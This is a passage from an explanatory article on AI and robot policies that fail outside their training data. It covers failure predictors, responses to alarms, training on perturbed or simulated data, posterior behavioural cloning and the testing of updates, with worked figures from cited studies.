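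The limit is sharper for software agents. In *Divergent Paths* (October 2026), Gill, Gogia and Guzmán tested a predictor that compares an agent's actions and their results with a few earlier runs of the same task, some successful and some failed. As with the sepsis alarm, they measured how often it scored a randomly chosen successful run higher than a randomly chosen failed one. For comparison, they gave the same earlier runs to an untrained copy with random weights.

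| Tasks in the test | Trained on this kind of task (%) | Trained only on other kinds (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 92.3 | 76.3–81.6 | 82.9 |
| Calling software functions | 87.9 | 74.5–77.7 | 80.7 |
| Medical diagnosis | 79.3 | 61.7–62.3 | 67.8 |

In all nine comparisons, a predictor trained only on other kinds of task did worse than the untrained one. Gill and colleagues explain that training had overwritten useful structure in the data that random weights preserve. A company that uses a trained predictor on a new kind of work could therefore get worse results than with an untrained one.

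The predictor was also often overconfident on familiar kinds of task. When it stopped only the customer-service runs whose outcome it predicted with a probability above 90 percent, it stopped 45 percent of runs, and 84 percent of those predictions were correct. With the threshold at 80 percent, it stopped 69 percent of runs, but only 74 percent of the predictions were correct.

### What to do after an alarm

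An alarm is useful only if it leaves time for a safe response. If a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second needs 1 metre to stop, an alarm half a metre from an obstacle is too late. Stopping must also be safe where it happens, which was not true for the car in the smoke.

Slowing down gives the system time to take another look. A policy like Mao and colleagues' can also steer back towards familiar situations if its model of the surroundings is still accurate. The system can hand over to a person if someone is free, but one unfamiliar event can set off alarms across a whole fleet, as the San Francisco power failure showed. A software agent can often pause safely before making a permanent change, and can keep reading files while it waits for permission to delete one.

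Knowing what is going wrong makes a specific correction possible. Podolinsky and colleagues' predictor also classifies failures into ten kinds, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. A robot could respond to a failed grasp by opening its gripper and approaching again, but this would not help with a lack of progress.

False alarms do the least harm when they affect only computing time. Gill and colleagues used their predictor to stop attempts early while training a customer-service agent, with the predicted outcome as the reward for each stopped attempt. One setting saved 47.3 percent of the computation, and the trained agent solved 31.9 percent of test tasks, compared with 35.0 percent after ordinary training. A looser threshold saved 63.0 percent, but the agent solved only 28.3 percent of the tasks.

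### More varied demonstrations

The most direct way to widen a learned action set is to record people doing the task in more places and with more objects. The training data then covers more situations and actions. Misleading cues also become weaker, because a landmark that predicts a left turn in one warehouse is unlikely to predict it across fifty.

A scaling law can help engineers estimate the benefit before they pay for the recordings. It is a formula fitted to results from smaller datasets, often of the form

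F = cN^(−b),

where F is the failure rate in new places, N is the number of places in the training data, and c and b are fitted constants. Suppose a robot trained in 10 warehouses fails 40 percent of its deliveries in new ones, and a robot trained in 40 warehouses fails 20 percent. Then b is 0.5, and each halving of the failure rate takes four times as many warehouses. Reaching 10 percent would take 160 and reaching 5 percent would take 640. At $10,000 per warehouse, the last step alone would cost $4.8 million.

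Such a forecast applies only to adding the kind of variety that engineers have measured. Recordings from more warehouses, for example, would not show the robot how to use a lifting fork. The kind of variety mattered for Gill and colleagues' predictor. When they trained it on runs by two language models instead of one, its score on runs by a third model rose from 79.5 to 83.5 percent. But when they trained it on two other kinds of task instead of one, its score on medical diagnosis stayed at about 62 percent.

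Adding more examples without new variety may help even less, as Emukpere and colleagues found with SmolVLA. Broad variety can help a lot, but it requires an enormous collection of recordings. Pretraining on such a collection raised the success rate of Figure's home robot from 9 to 56 percent.

### Deliberate disturbances in training

Engineers can also create variety by disturbing the examples they already have. Lv and colleagues used this method, which they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, to repair their imitation-trained agent. They disturbed 30 percent of the training examples in three ways:

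- **Changed feedback.** In the middle of a successful run, a tool returns something unexpected, such as a notice that another tool has replaced it. The example then shows the right correction.
- **Unsolvable tasks.** An essential tool fails and has no substitute, and the example ends with a refusal.
- **Changed names.** Another program rewords the tools' names and descriptions or adds meaningless characters.

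They then gave the agent four of their hardest tests. The first three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with undisturbed problems. The last column shows how often the agent correctly refused a task that a broken tool had made impossible.

| Training examples | Familiar name, new meaning | Sent to another tool | Reversed dependencies | Correct refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
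| Ordinary only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| With changed feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| With unsolvable tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| With changed names | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| With all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

Training on each disturbance mainly reduced the failures that disturbance caused. Practice with unexpected feedback almost eliminated the loss when a message sent the agent to another tool, but it hardly affected refusals, which improved only with examples of unsolvable tasks. Training with changed tool names was a partial exception because it also reduced the loss from reversed dependencies. Lv and colleagues think this happened because the agent had to rely on the tools' descriptions once their names were unreliable.

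An agent could score 100 percent on the last test by refusing everything, but this one stayed close to its normal accuracy on the other three. However, the refusal test used the same kind of fatal error as the training examples, so it shows that the agent learned to refuse in a situation like those it had practised. It gives little evidence about tasks that are impossible for another reason, such as a missing detail in the question.

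The method takes little human effort because programs generate the disturbances, but engineers must anticipate which kinds matter and choose what proportion of the examples to disturb. The agent refused correctly 90.4 percent of the time with 20 percent disturbed examples and 96.4 percent with 40 percent. At 40 percent, however, it lost slightly more accuracy on the other tests than at 30 percent. Lv and colleagues suggest that too many disturbances crowd out examples of ordinary work.

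### Simulating rare events

Some events are too rare or dangerous to record often. If a car encounters heavy smoke once in a million miles, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week will encounter it about twice a week. A simulator can generate thousands of smoky roads overnight, and a policy can crash in them without hurting anyone.

Showing a rare event often can distort the policy's response to ordinary scenes. Suppose a grey camera image appears in 90 percent of smoky scenes and 1 percent of ordinary ones. If smoke fills 10 percent of the simulated scenes, the probability of smoke given a grey image is

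0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 91 percent.

If smoke really occurs in one scene in 100,000, the same calculation gives about 0.09 percent. A car that learned only from the simulator's frequencies might brake for about 1,100 harmless grey images for every real fire. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each simulated scene to match how often it occurs in reality, but they need a good estimate of that frequency.

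The simulation must also resemble the real event closely enough, and Morgan and colleagues' simulator predicted real success rates only moderately well. A small amount of real data can help make up for the differences. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a failure predictor in simulation and set its threshold on real runs, and it outperformed one trained on more expensive real data. But a simulator contains only the rare events that its designers included or its rules can produce, so an event nobody anticipated may be missing from both the recordings and the simulation.

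### Practice in the real environment

A system can also improve by practising the task in the environment where it will be used. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward for success, whereas DAgger relies on a demonstrator to correct the system's mistakes. But a policy learns little about actions it never tries, and ordinary behaviour cloning may give zero probability to an action that the demonstrator used only occasionally. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that in some tasks with too few demonstrations, about half the time cloning gives zero probability to an action the policy needs, and practice with the cloned policy then cannot reveal the best behaviour.

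Their remedy, posterior behavioural cloning, keeps more of the demonstrator's possible actions available where the recordings are thin. For a list of A actions, it estimates the probability of action a in situation s as

(n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A),

where n(s) is the number of recorded visits to the situation and n(s, a) is the number of times the demonstrator chose the action there. This is the average over all the ways the demonstrator might behave, given the recordings, if every way was equally plausible beforehand. The final policy mixes a small share of this estimate with the cloned policy. For a 100-step delivery with five commands, that share is 1 percent.

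Suppose the drivers turned left on every recorded visit to two junctions, one with 3 visits and the other with 3,000. These are the probabilities of reversing:

| Recorded visits | Cloned policy (%) | Posterior estimate (%) | Final policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 12.5 | 0.125 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

The robot would try reversing about once in 800 visits to the first junction and once in 300,000 visits to the second. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would also let the robot try reversing, but would disrupt its driving at junctions where the recordings already show what to do.

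A robot arm can make too many different movements to list, so Wagenmaker and colleagues use disagreement among networks instead of counts. They add noise to the recorded actions in proportion to that disagreement, then train the policy on the noisy actions. To improve the policy through practice, they run it, train value estimates on its successes and failures, and use those estimates to pick the best of several proposed actions.

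| Test | Ordinary cloning, before practice | Posterior cloning, before practice | Ordinary cloning, after practice | Posterior cloning, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated kitchen tasks, 2,000 practice runs each | 22.2% | 23.5% | 36.3% | 63.4% |
| Real robot, put corn in a pot, 100 practice runs | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Real robot, pick up a banana, 100 practice runs | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

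Posterior cloning did not harm performance before practice, and in the simulated tasks it improved much more with practice than ordinary cloning did. Adding equal noise everywhere gave 47.6 percent after practice, so it mattered where the noise was added. The real-robot tests were small, but their results were consistent with the simulations.

The benefit seems to come mostly from having more possible actions to choose from, rather than from better exploration. On one simulated lifting task, Wagenmaker and colleagues used an ordinary cloned policy for practice and the posterior policy only to propose actions in the final test. This succeeded 82.7 percent of the time, about the same as using the posterior policy throughout (81.3 percent) and well above using the cloned policy throughout (68.1 percent).

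Practice on a real robot takes time, wears out parts and requires someone to reset the objects. Training the group of networks requires more computation, and the lifting task worked best with 100 of them.

### Random actions in unfamiliar situations

Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, designed a policy to explore wherever its demonstrations give no guidance. It begins as a cloned policy, then learns by maximising

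E[Q(s, a)] − α × D(π, π_BC),

where Q is the estimated value of an action, D measures how far the new policy π has moved from the cloned policy π_BC, and α sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty protects skills the policy learned from the demonstrations. In an unfamiliar situation, however, an ordinary cloned network may strongly favour an arbitrary action, and the penalty then holds the new policy close to it.

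Palenicek and colleagues changed the network so that its choices approach an even spread over all actions as states get further from the demonstrations. Far from the demonstrations, the penalty no longer favours any action, so the policy can try them all. This network had clear benefits over a standard one in 6 of 11 simulated manipulation tasks. The complete method was the only one compared that ever stacked three blocks, but it improved on its cloned policy by only 10 percent in that task.

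Random choice is acceptable in a simulator that can be restarted, but it can be dangerous elsewhere. Suppose the warehouse robot reaches an unfamiliar stairwell and picks each of its five commands with equal probability. The chance that it drives forward at least once in ten decisions is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Engineers could limit its random choices to commands they know are safe there, but then it could not discover a useful action outside that list. They could also make it stop whenever a detector flags the situation as unfamiliar, but this protects the robot only if the detector flags the stairwell.

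### Continued learning after release

A company can keep collecting records from its released systems and use them for further training. These records add situations that the designers did not foresee, but new training can damage old skills.

Palenicek and colleagues found that performance dropped severely when other methods began reinforcement learning from a cloned policy. These methods start with random value estimates, so the policy soon abandons good actions for ones whose value is overestimated. In simulated tasks with a robot hand, some methods needed between 100,000 and 1 million further steps to regain their starting performance. Palenicek and colleagues avoid most of this drop by training the value estimates on the demonstrations first and penalising large changes to the policy. When they replaced the penalty with a standard term that only encourages varied actions, learning failed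 completely in 6 of the 11 tasks. But a strong penalty also slows improvement when the cloned policy is weak.

Such losses are not inevitable, since Xi and colleagues' language model forgot little when it trained in one environment after another. But like the original recordings, records from released systems contain outcomes only for the actions the policy chose, and they may not show which of those actions were mistakes.

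Each update must be tested on old skills as well as new ones. By the rule of three, a company needs about 30,000 test runs without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If it releases an update every week, it needs that many runs every week, or a simulator accurate enough to replace most of them.
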